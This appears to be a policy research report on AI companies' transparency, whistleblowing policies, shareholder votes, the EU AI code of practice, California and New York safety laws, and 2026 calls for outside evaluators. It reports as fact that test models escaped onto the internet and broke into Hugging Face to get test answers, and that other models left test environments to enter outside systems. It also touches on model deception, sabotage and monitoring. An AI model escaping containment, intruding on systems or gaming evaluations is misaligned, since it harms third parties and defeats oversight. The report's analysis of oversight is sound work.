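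Some companies stopped disclosing information they had published before. In 2024 AI21 Labs published its model's computing power, energy use and carbon emissions, but in 2025 it published none of them. The third edition's indicators still covered all three, so a change in the indicators can't explain the omission. Mistral's score fell by 37 points and Meta's by 29. Mistral had stopped submitting reports but Meta had not, so a refusal to take part can't explain Meta's decline.

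Disclosure about the security of model weights, by contrast, increased. Wang and colleagues had found very little public evidence that companies were keeping their White House commitments on weight security. In the 2025 index, eight of the 13 companies disclosed how they prevented theft of their weights. Wan and colleagues attribute the improvement to new disclosures some companies made for the index. Their indicator may also have been easier to meet than the three items Wang and colleagues used, and the two studies cover different companies. Still, Anthropic and Google both earned the point, although they had cited security as a reason to withhold information on other indicators.

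### Policies for employees who raise concerns

A whistleblowing policy sets out how staff can report wrongdoing or danger, who investigates, and how the company protects whistleblowers from retaliation. In July 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, launched a campaign asking developers to publish their policies. AIWI's *AI Companies* says a company should first publish its policy, then evidence of how well it works, such as the number of reports and of complaints about retaliation.

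According to the Whistleblowing International Network's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025), OpenAI was the only frontier AI developer that had already published its whistleblowing policy. It did so in October 2024, after a public dispute over its agreements with employees. The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* recounts that departing employees had to sign agreements not to criticise the company if they wanted to keep their vested shares. Insiders also complained that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements seemed to require them to get permission before approaching regulators, which OpenAI denied.

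The AI Whistleblower Initiative's launch statement (2025) named five companies that had not published their whistleblowing policies. Anthropic, one of the five, has since published its policy. The companies' records in the table come mostly from Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, which reported in December 2025 that Anthropic was about to publish.

| Developer | Record on employee speech before the campaign | Policy public by early 2026? |
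|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Dropped its non-disparagement rule and published a policy in 2024 | Yes, revised in January 2026 |
| Anthropic | Backed a California AI safety bill in 2024, but criticised its whistleblower protections | Yes |
| xAI | Backed the same bill | No |
| Google DeepMind | Google had a public dispute with Timnit Gebru, an AI ethicist | No |
| Meta | Enforced a contract clause that barred a former director from promoting her critical book | No |
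| Mistral | – | No, as of Anthropic's publication |

AIWI notes that some of the companies in the last four rows had published fragments of their policies. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not answer Transformer's questions about whether they would publish their policies. One company, which AIWI's founder Karl Koch declined to name, sent the campaign a cease-and-desist letter.

The request was easy to check and required little work from a company that already had a policy. Yet only one of the five companies agreed, and its earlier record doesn't clearly explain why. Anthropic and xAI had both backed a bill that protected whistleblowers, but of the two, only Anthropic had objected to those protections. It later took more favourable positions. In September 2025 it praised a new California law that protects AI whistleblowers, and by November it had told the Future of Life Institute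 that it planned to share more about its policy (*Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency*, 2025). Both statements came after the campaign began, so they don't count as prior positions and may even be responses to it.

Anthropic might also have published without the campaign. Koch welcomed its acting without a scandal or direct pressure from a regulator, but the new law had just drawn attention to the subject. OpenAI might likewise have revised its policy without AIWI's assessment. AIWI evaluated the 2024 policy and sent OpenAI the findings, and OpenAI later released a much fuller, 13-page version, but it told AIWI that the revision was already under way when the assessment arrived.

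Publishing a policy also doesn't show that it protects anyone. Transformer pointed out that OpenAI's original policy lacked specific guarantees and sent complaints through the company's legal team, which would also have to defend the company. Some insiders told AIWI that they did not know their employer's procedures and felt uncomfortable asking. Publishing a policy helps those employees directly and lets outsiders criticise it. Outsiders would still need the figures that AIWI requests in its second step to learn whether the company follows the policy.

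### Votes on AI at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta

Shareholders of listed developers can put their requests to a vote, using the process that McDonnell and colleagues studied at other large companies. *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, covers the results at three of these developers. Average support for AI proposals fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. The proposals changed from year to year, which may partly explain the fall.

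In one of the 2026 proposals, shareholders asked Alphabet, Amazon and Meta to report how each would meet its existing commitments on greenhouse gas emissions given the energy that AI requires. All three boards opposed the proposal, arguing that they already published relevant information, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Their opposition would be surprising if companies mainly agreed to requests on matters where they had already taken a position. A board could support a climate target and still think another report unnecessary. It could also fear that the report would show the company was likely to miss its target, which would be more embarrassing because of the earlier commitment.

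Shareholders also asked Amazon to report whether its sales of AI matched its published Responsible AI Approach. PRI's *Report on the alignment of sale and deployment of artificial intelligence* lists the proposal as omitted, so it did not go to a vote. Amazon tried to exclude more proposals than the other two companies. In 2025 it gave notice that it intended to exclude twelve, but four still reached the ballot, and shareholders withdrew three. In 2026, when the SEC's staff had stopped judging most requests to exclude proposals, Amazon gave notice on seven, and none reached the ballot.

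A limited search found no published agreement under which shareholders withdrew an AI proposal at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft or Apple, though private settlements may exist. It also found no 2026 votes on AI at Microsoft or Apple. Repeated requests have not succeeded at Alphabet. *Generative AI is in the crosshairs at Meta and Alphabet annual meetings* (Goldman, 2024) describes a 2024 request by Alphabet shareholders for a report on AI-generated misinformation, and the subject was on the ballot again in 2026.

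### Founders' votes and private ownership

Alphabet and Meta each have a class of shares with ten votes per share. These shares give the founders 52.9% of the votes at Alphabet and 60.8% at Meta, although they own less than a fifth of either company's economic value. No proposal can win a majority at Meta without Mark Zuckerberg's support.

If everyone voted in 2026, shareholders other than Meta's founders cast 39.2% of the votes. If the founders also voted against a proposal, overall support of 10.2% means support of about 26% (10.2 / 39.2) among the other shareholders. The table gives this adjusted figure in brackets for three proposals.

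| Proposal | Alphabet | Amazon | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on meeting climate commitments despite AI's energy use | 7.4% (16%) | 18.4% | 6.9% (18%) |
| Report on the risks of how the company obtains AI data | 12.3% (26%) | – | 10.2% (26%) |
| One vote per share | 31.2% (66%) | – | 26.5% (68%) |

Once the founders' votes are removed, the climate proposal did about as well at Alphabet and Meta as at Amazon. The adjusted figures are too low if some outside shareholders didn't vote. The founders' votes blocked the proposal for equal voting rights, which most other shareholders wanted, but the AI proposals would have lost even without them. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) removes all of the ten-vote shares and estimates support for equal voting rights at 96%. On the same basis, the proposal about AI data would have received about 38%.

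Founder control matters more for what happens after a vote. Ertimur and colleagues found that directors who ignored majority votes were more likely to lose their seats. At Meta, Zuckerberg can re-elect a director whom most other shareholders oppose. This reduces what the company loses by refusing a request, so even a large protest vote is a weaker threat than it would be elsewhere.

Shareholders in a privately held developer cannot use the SEC's process. Large investors can still press managers in private, but a campaign group cannot buy a few shares on the stock market and file a proposal. OpenAI and Anthropic were both privately held until late 2026. OpenAI was still unlisted on 1 December, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) puts its expected share offering in the first half of 2027.

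Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, but public investors gained little control. Its seven founders jointly hold one share with 50.1% of the votes, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to keep the company to its public mission, elects four of the seven directors. Under the SEC's holding rule, someone who first bought $2,000 of stock on the day of the listing would have to wait until November 2029 to file a shareholder proposal.

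These arrangements protect managers both from investors who want more disclosure and from investors who want the company to cut safety spending. On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised not to "bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Outsiders cannot easily enforce that promise, because the founders who made the arrangements also control the votes.

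When Anthropic sought to sell shares to the public, securities law required it to disclose some information that no requester had obtained. Its prospectus revealed about $895 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Anthropic had earned none of the nine points for computing in the 2025 transparency index, although the index covers the resources behind one model, while the prospectus covers the whole company's contracts.

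### Cost, secrecy, legal risk and prior positions

The effort needed to prepare information explains little of this record. AI21 Labs and Writer are far smaller than Google or Meta, yet they scored much higher on the index. A company with a whistleblowing policy could publish it in an afternoon. Some companies may have skipped the index's report because several internal teams might have had to contribute to it and approve it, but the effort involved can't explain which subjects companies left out.

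Commercial secrecy is a more convincing explanation for why companies disclose little about computing power. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies see their huge investments in it as an advantage over competitors. Developers disclose the least about computing power for the models that outsiders think used the most. IBM and Writer, the only companies to earn every point on the subject, had much smaller investments to protect. IBM put the total cost of its Granite model at $10 million, and Writer put the total cost of its own model at $7 million to $8 million.

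Secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold a whistleblowing policy. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that employees might expose trade secrets. That argument concerns what an employee might reveal. AIWI replies that the policy itself describes a procedure and contains nothing a competitor could use.

Legal risk is a plausible explanation for why developers disclose little about some subjects. Copyright owners have sued several developers over training data, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion, so a list of data sources could become evidence. Twelve of the 13 companies in the index published evaluations of what their models could do, but only four published evaluations of the risks before or at release. Such risk evaluations might help someone harmed by a model to sue. All 13 published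 their terms of use, which can help a company defend itself in court. But marketing would produce some of the same pattern, because publishing good test results helps sell models and publishing bad ones doesn't.

Lawyers might hesitate over a whistleblowing policy for a similar reason, since AIWI wants it to state clearly that employees can enforce the rights it gives them. A company may also want to keep a weak policy private. Bourveau and colleagues found a similar pattern in workforce data. The developers that kept their policies private haven't said enough publicly to show which reason matters.

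A developer's past openness is a poor guide to its later openness. Of the six companies that appeared in all three editions of the index, Meta scored highest in 2023 and OpenAI second highest, but in 2025 Meta came last and OpenAI second to last. Openness also varies by subject, so a requester who knows how open a developer is on one subject may guess wrong about another. *Silent Updates* (2026) scored nine developers on how well they disclose changes to models already in use. They earned 44% of the available points on average, and OpenAI came first with 62%. In the 2025 index, OpenAI had earned no points for disclosing its computing power or the size and make-up of its training data.

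## Europe's code of practice and US state laws on AI safety

The developers that ignored requests for more disclosure broke no law. The European Union and several US states have since required some of what was requested. Under the decision rule used earlier, a heavy enough penalty should make a company comply regardless of its public positions. But those positions could still influence what the law requires, since companies lobby over its contents.

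### A voluntary code for compulsory duties

According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the EU's AI Act requires every company that provides a general-purpose AI model to document the model, give certain information to authorities and to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including biological and chemical incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control.

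Independent experts drafted the code of practice, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025 as a voluntary way for companies to show compliance. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties but must prove in another way that it meets them. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the code itself creates no legal obligations, so signing commits a company to less than it might seem.

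The code has three chapters. In the transparency chapter, companies agree to fill in and update a standard form about each model and to answer requests for information, generally within 14 days, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice*. The copyright chapter covers the copyright policy the Act requires.

The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Signatories must have a safety framework, reassess it at least once a year and send each update to the Commission's AI Office within five business days. They must also divide responsibility for risk among their staff. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) names four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its owners, and providing assurance that the system works. It compares these rules with good practice in other safety-critical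 industries, so this part of the code may require more of AI developers than their own frameworks did.

### Who signed

About 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 full signatories, without explaining the drop. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act, as Kroet reported in July 2025.

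| Company | Earlier public position | Response to the code |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Made the White House and Seoul commitments; had frameworks before Seoul | Signed |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Made the White House and Seoul commitments; published frameworks after Seoul | Signed |
| Mistral | Made the Seoul commitments but published no framework; asked for a two-year delay to the AI Act | Signed |
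| xAI | Made the Seoul commitments; backed California's 2024 AI safety bill | Signed the safety chapter only |
| Meta | Made the White House and Seoul commitments; criticised the Commission's work on general-purpose AI | Refused |

Meta's record on safety suggested it would sign, but it refused, consistent with its earlier complaint that the Commission's work stifled innovation. The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* names Mistral among the European companies that had just asked for the delay. The Commission refused the delay, and Mistral signed anyway. Unless researchers decide in advance whether positions on safety or positions on EU regulation count, they can make the claim fit either company.

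Among the sixteen original Seoul signatories, companies that published safety frameworks were more likely to sign the code, as expected, but this is weak evidence. Of the ten that published frameworks, six signed the whole code and xAI signed part of it. Of the six that did not, only IBM and Mistral signed. But companies that sell few models in Europe, which may include Naver and Zhipu, had little reason to sign regardless of what they had said before.

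Signing may also have required little change. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that, shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI set out how its safety, security and transparency work matched the code. Meta already had a safety framework too, so existing safety practices can't explain why the two companies responded differently.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

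The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can request technical documents, evaluate models, demand corrective steps and impose fines. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Office can also restrict a model's access to the market. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. Enforcement starts only in 2027 for models that were already on the market when the duties began in August 2025, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

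The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One set covered security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models after release, and its recipients reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the office. If a company's answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate its model itself.

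The AI Office chose its second group of companies for what they had failed to do, whereas New York's comptroller had chosen companies for what they had said. The second group's replies could therefore show whether a legal demand changes the behavior of companies that ignored gentler requests. For now, the figure shows only that more than 30 companies had published no summary a year after the duty began, and some of them may offer only older models. A limited search found no fine or order against a model provider as of early December 2026.

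The summary of training content is probably the Act's biggest departure from what developers were already doing. They had scored lowest on training data in the 2025 transparency index. Mistral and OpenAI could sign the code without having been open about their training data before, because the Act would require the summary whether or not they signed.

The AI Office can also influence how much the code requires after companies sign it. According to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the office said at a meeting with signatories in July 2026 that they may use "marginal risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances and under strict standards of evidence. These clauses typically let a developer accept a risk because other companies' models already pose it. If the office enforces this view, signatories will find it harder to justify loosening their safeguards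 by pointing to competitors, as Anthropic's revised policy allows.

### Old and new duties in California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its heaviest duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The legislature acknowledged in the law's findings, reproduced in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that some developers did not report enough to protect the public.

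| Duty | Situation before the law |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | The leading developers already did |
| Publish a report on each new frontier model | Many developers published similar documents |
| Give reasons within 30 days for changing the framework | Promised in general terms at Seoul |
| Follow the framework or risk a fine | No specific penalty |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state, within 24 hours if lives are at risk | Voluntary |
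| Send the state an assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Voluntary |
| Don't retaliate against whistleblowers who report serious risks | Company policies, mostly unpublished |

The duties to report to the state are the clearest additions, but the assessments of internal use are confidential. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that such reports may be hard to verify without access to the developer's systems, though it also suggests that developers have little to gain from misleading the state. SB 53 does not require outside evaluation. A developer's public reports must describe the role of third-party evaluators only if it used any, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

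The fine is up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, and what counts as a violation remains unclear, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). In the decision rule, the fine raises H, the loss from contradicting a public position. It raises R, the loss from withdrawing one, much less, because a company can revise its framework if it publishes the new text and a justification. A developer can therefore remove a promise before breaking it, or write it vaguely enough that nobody can prove a violation.

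The first public dispute was over vague wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI treated as a high cybersecurity risk. The group said OpenAI hadn't put in place the extra safeguards against deception and sabotage that its own framework required for such a model. Fortune (2026) reported that the group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguous but required those safeguards only when a model also had long-range autonomy. The state attorney general's office would say only that it was committed to enforcing the law.

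### How developers' positions on state laws changed

SB 53 replaced a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required safety tests before release and held developers accountable for harm, according to The Hill. Anthropic and xAI backed the stricter bill, while OpenAI and other large technology companies opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. Legislative staff described SB 53 as much narrower and "very light-touch" in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

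Anthropic endorsed SB 53, praising it for leaving developers free to decide how to implement their safety measures. Anthropic already published its own framework, so the bill's main requirement would add little burden for it, and would also bind its competitors. OpenAI and Meta fought the bill, according to a news report reposted by meetrajeshwar (2025), *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law*. OpenAI also had a framework, so existing practice does not explain its opposition well. It may have objected to the legal penalties or to the prospect of different rules in each state.

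The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI opposed SB 53, supported it only after Newsom signed it, and then backed laws with stronger requirements in New York and Illinois. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing had escaped onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in search of the test's answers. OpenAI disclosed the incident, although SB 53 did not require it to.

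OpenAI made a narrow request for the law to cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. What had just happened closely fit that description. OpenAI calls its wider strategy "reverse federalism", in which states pass compatible laws that eventually become a national standard. Nathan Calvin, who has tracked the company's lobbying, found its claim to have supported SB 53 "a little funny" but welcomed the request.

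This sequence fits poorly with the idea that companies agree to a law because of what they said before. OpenAI's support came after the law, and its most ambitious request came after an embarrassing accident. Once a company has to comply in one state, it benefits if its competitors face the same rules and if other states' rules are similar. A modest state law might also reduce support for a stricter national one, as voluntary programmes reduced support for regulation in Malhotra and colleagues' experiments, though nobody seems to have tested this.

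A coalition of state attorneys general cited different laws, telling OpenAI that the breach might have violated consumer protection and data privacy statutes, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

### Compliance with SB 53 in 2026

If SB 53 extended existing practice to unwilling companies, some developers should have published their first framework in 2026. There is little evidence that any did. METR's counts imply that twelve developers already had one by December 2025. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), published the following September, also counts twelve. If these are the same twelve, the law had not yet led any other developer to publish one.

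SB 53 may not have covered the companies without a framework. It does not require developers with less than $500 million in revenue to publish one, and large companies such as IBM and Samsung may not train models powerful enough to be covered. Most of the companies that the law clearly covers had promised a framework at Seoul and kept that promise, so their compliance is weak evidence of how the law affects other companies.

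Revisions to the frameworks provide better evidence, because the law could require something of them that companies weren't already doing. Zhu compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks, tracing 710 commitments across twelve revisions, and checked whether each company's own account of a revision identified what had changed. By a strict standard, 64% of the material changes were "silent", meaning that a reader of the account could not tell which commitment had changed and in which direction. By a lenient standard, which counts a change as silent only if the account did not mention even the general type of commitment, 30% were. Companies were more likely to leave out changes that weakened a commitment (70%) than changes that strengthened one (52%).

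The rate did not fall after SB 53 took effect. By the strict standard, it was 60% in the three earlier revisions that came with an account and 67% in the five later ones. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law had no effect. Language models also did most of the coding, and no other person independently checked Zhu's decisions. Still, the result is easy to understand, because SB 53 requires a company to justify changes to its framework, which it can do in general terms without listing what it altered. The EU code requires a changelog, but that too can describe changes in general terms. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and its direction.

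Meta and xAI, the two developers with the most mixed records, revised their frameworks in different directions. Meta, which had opposed SB 53 and refused the EU code, added 57 commitments in 2026, more than any other company added in any revision. It also strengthened 13 and weakened or removed 11. xAI's revision of June 2026 weakened, removed or moved 24 commitments, strengthened 10 and added 10, and Zhu found no account of the changes. If SB 53 covers xAI and these changes count as a material modification, a term the law doesn't define, xAI seems to have missed the 30-day deadline for giving its reasons, unless it published them somewhere Zhu did not find.

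Zhu's figures add up to 121 new commitments in the six revisions since the law took effect, compared with 52 in the six before. The law may have led companies to write fuller frameworks, but Meta accounts for almost half of the later total. The EU's requirements were also approaching, and companies may have added commitments because of the law, the EU's requirements, or neither.

Anthropic wrote a separate document for the law, the Frontier Compliance Framework. It can therefore change its voluntary policy without affecting what California can enforce. Zhu found that the February 2026 rewrite of the policy moved some security-audit commitments into the compliance document, and that the policy's announcement did not mention the move. Outsiders who want to hold Anthropic to a commitment therefore first have to find out which document contains it. Anthropic's changelog describes four versions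 of the compliance document between December 2025 and July 2026, but the company has withdrawn the first three, so outsiders cannot check the changelog against them.

### Audits in California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 relies on developers to report on themselves. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) criticises it for requiring companies to disclose what they intend to do, without any check on whether they do it. California passed two laws on AI audits in September 2026, but these mostly impose duties on auditors.

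From 2029, AB 1405 will require anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with California law to be on a state register. Auditors must be independent of the company, cannot review their own earlier work and must report whether the company followed its internal safety standards. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of state-vetted auditors. Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. A developer that does could benefit if it is sued over harm from a model, because SB 813 makes an audit relevant, though not conclusive, in such cases. This makes an audit more attractive to companies that are already willing to have one, but puts hardly any pressure on others.

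OpenAI supported both bills, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them and warned of a separate Californian regime, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Nine days after signing the bills, Newsom ordered officials to implement them faster. He also asked for advice on stronger measures, including independent checks of developers' frameworks and wider reporting of incidents in which a developer loses control of a model. Wider reporting would address the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed.

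New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. Like California's SB 53, it requires large developers to publish and implement safety frameworks, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), and to send the state confidential reports on internal use. A developer that complies with SB 53 will already be doing much of what New York requires. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring independent audits from 2028. Few developers already have such audits, yet OpenAI backed the law. Other developers' positions on the New York and Illinois laws are harder to establish.

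### Does law reach the unwilling, or repeat what companies already do?

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that the strictest bills failed while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. SB 1047, which failed, and SB 53, which passed, fit this pattern well. If lawmakers will require no more than developers' existing policies do, those policies matter even when a law leaves companies no choice, because they influence what the law requires.

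But the pattern doesn't prove that companies caused it. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that it applied strict standards based on a model's size, whether or not anyone used the model in high-risk settings. He then convened a group of experts, and SB 53 follows their report. Lawmakers may also copy companies' frameworks simply because the companies have already written them and shown that a developer can operate under them.

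Several duties also go beyond what companies had volunteered, including the EU's summaries of training content, California's reports on internal use and Illinois's audits. These duties are better tests of whether law changes what unwilling companies do, and early results are mixed. More than 30 companies had published no summary when the AI Office wrote to them, and xAI seems to have revised its framework without explanation. The reports on internal use are confidential, so only the state can see whether companies file them properly, and the audits have not begun.

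The AI Office could learn more from the companies it has already contacted. It knows which of them published a summary after a legally backed request, and it could compare them with companies that published one unprompted. If most of the contacted companies comply, regardless of what they had said about openness or European regulation, that would be good evidence that a large enough penalty makes prior positions unimportant. It would not show whether the summaries contain anything the companies minded revealing.

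## Requests for outside evaluators and slower development in 2026

In the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, AI agents entered real systems without authorisation. Anthropic has disclosed that its models also left test environments and entered other organisations' systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

By the end of September, staff at AI companies had called for ways to slow AI development, Anthropic's chief executive had called for outsiders to work inside AI companies, and the White House had asked developers to accept outside audits. No law backed these requests, so the developers' earlier positions could influence their answers more than in the case of SB 53.

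### Earlier positions

Anthropic and OpenAI had both supported outside testing for years. Amodei (2023) told a Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that Anthropic had submitted its models to independent evaluators. In 2025 Anthropic wanted governments to help such evaluators measure security risks. Amodei went further in June 2026 in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where, according to The Decoder, he called for compulsory testing by qualified third parties and for a government agency that could block dangerous models.

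OpenAI had supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) describes outside evaluations as playing a "critical role" in safety.

Google had accepted a different kind of outside scrutiny, government review of frontier models. Fortune (2026) reported that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed an order on such reviews that President Trump issued in June. According to Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, OpenAI, Google and others were submitting models for a voluntary review later that month, and the White House was urging Meta to join them. xAI's clearest earlier position was its support for California's failed SB 1047.

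Developers had said less in favour of slowing down. In February, Anthropic had dropped its unilateral pledge to pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as a leading proponent of faster AI development.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and more than 1,200 the next day (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Amodei was one of the signatories.

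The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). They wanted governments and companies to be able to slow development if it became necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

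The employees addressed their request to the government, so companies could only say whether they agreed with it. OpenAI did so in a statement quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi. It said that the world might at some point need to pace AI development, and that it hoped to contribute to work on this led by the US government. The statement gave no date or threshold and made no promise about OpenAI's own models, so nobody could check whether the company had followed through.

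The statement did give OpenAI a dated public position on pacing about six weeks before Amodei raised the subject. When Altman then agreed with Amodei, he was following a position his company had already taken. But OpenAI had adopted it just after the Hugging Face breach, which Altman called the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". The breach could explain both OpenAI's statement and Altman's agreement with Amodei.

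### Amodei's call

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) lists the essay's three proposals: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to outside evaluators on its own. Altman agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier and promised to match Anthropic's commitment. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right".

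A company can admit outside evaluators regardless of what its competitors do, but it can't coordinate a slowdown with competitors who refuse. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators but did not promise to slow down alone. This was fairly consistent with its earlier position, since it had made much the same distinction when it dropped its pause pledge.

Anthropic's own chief executive made the proposal, so the company's commitment isn't evidence that it responds to outsiders. OpenAI's response is more informative because Altman was answering a competitor.

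Both companies' earlier positions mostly concerned tests of models, and embedded evaluators go beyond that. Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, explains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) why it thinks such tests are not enough. Outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then the company may have used it internally for months, and some of the worst failures could happen during that time. Many risks also depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. And a model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. Apollo therefore argues that evaluators need the same access as employees. Apollo was preparing to do this work itself, so it had an interest in the outcome.

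### The White House accord

On 29 September, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord with Trump. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* sets out the four layers of control it describes:

- Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses it as well.
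- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties and no agency supervises it. It doesn't name the auditors or specify what they must test. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and the text says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

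The accord keeps a weaker form of Amodei's first proposal, since it calls for an outside evaluator but not for employee-like access. It does not address the pace of development. Trump did not want to slow the industry, so the White House was unlikely to ask for slower development.

Like the 2023 commitments, the published text lists only companies that agreed. Amazon and Microsoft signed in 2023 but not in 2026, and it isn't clear whether the White House asked them to sign again.

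On 3 December, administration officials met representatives of the signatories and set dates, according to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. They will aim to have a board committee meet by 31 January 2027 and committed to having minimum internal standards by the same date. This gives outsiders something to check for the first time, at least if the companies announce whom they hire.

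### Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Only Anthropic and OpenAI had named outside evaluators under these promises by early December. The table shows all five developers' answers.

| Developer | Position before the incidents | Answer to Amodei's call | Signed the accord | Evaluators named by early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Wanted compulsory outside testing | Committed itself to embedded evaluators | Yes | METR, SecureBio, Accenture |
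| OpenAI | Supported outside testing of models | Promised to match Anthropic | Yes | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce, Goodfire |
| Google | Joined the government's model review | No promise found | Yes | None found |
| Meta | Had not joined the review by late June | Doubted that a slowdown was necessary | Yes | None found |
| xAI | Backed a bill requiring safety tests | Musk endorsed it | Yes | None found |

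"None found" reflects a limited search, and the deadline for hiring an auditor had not passed. Google had tried another approach before the September requests. On 27 August, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments for evaluations. This differs from having outsiders work inside the company.

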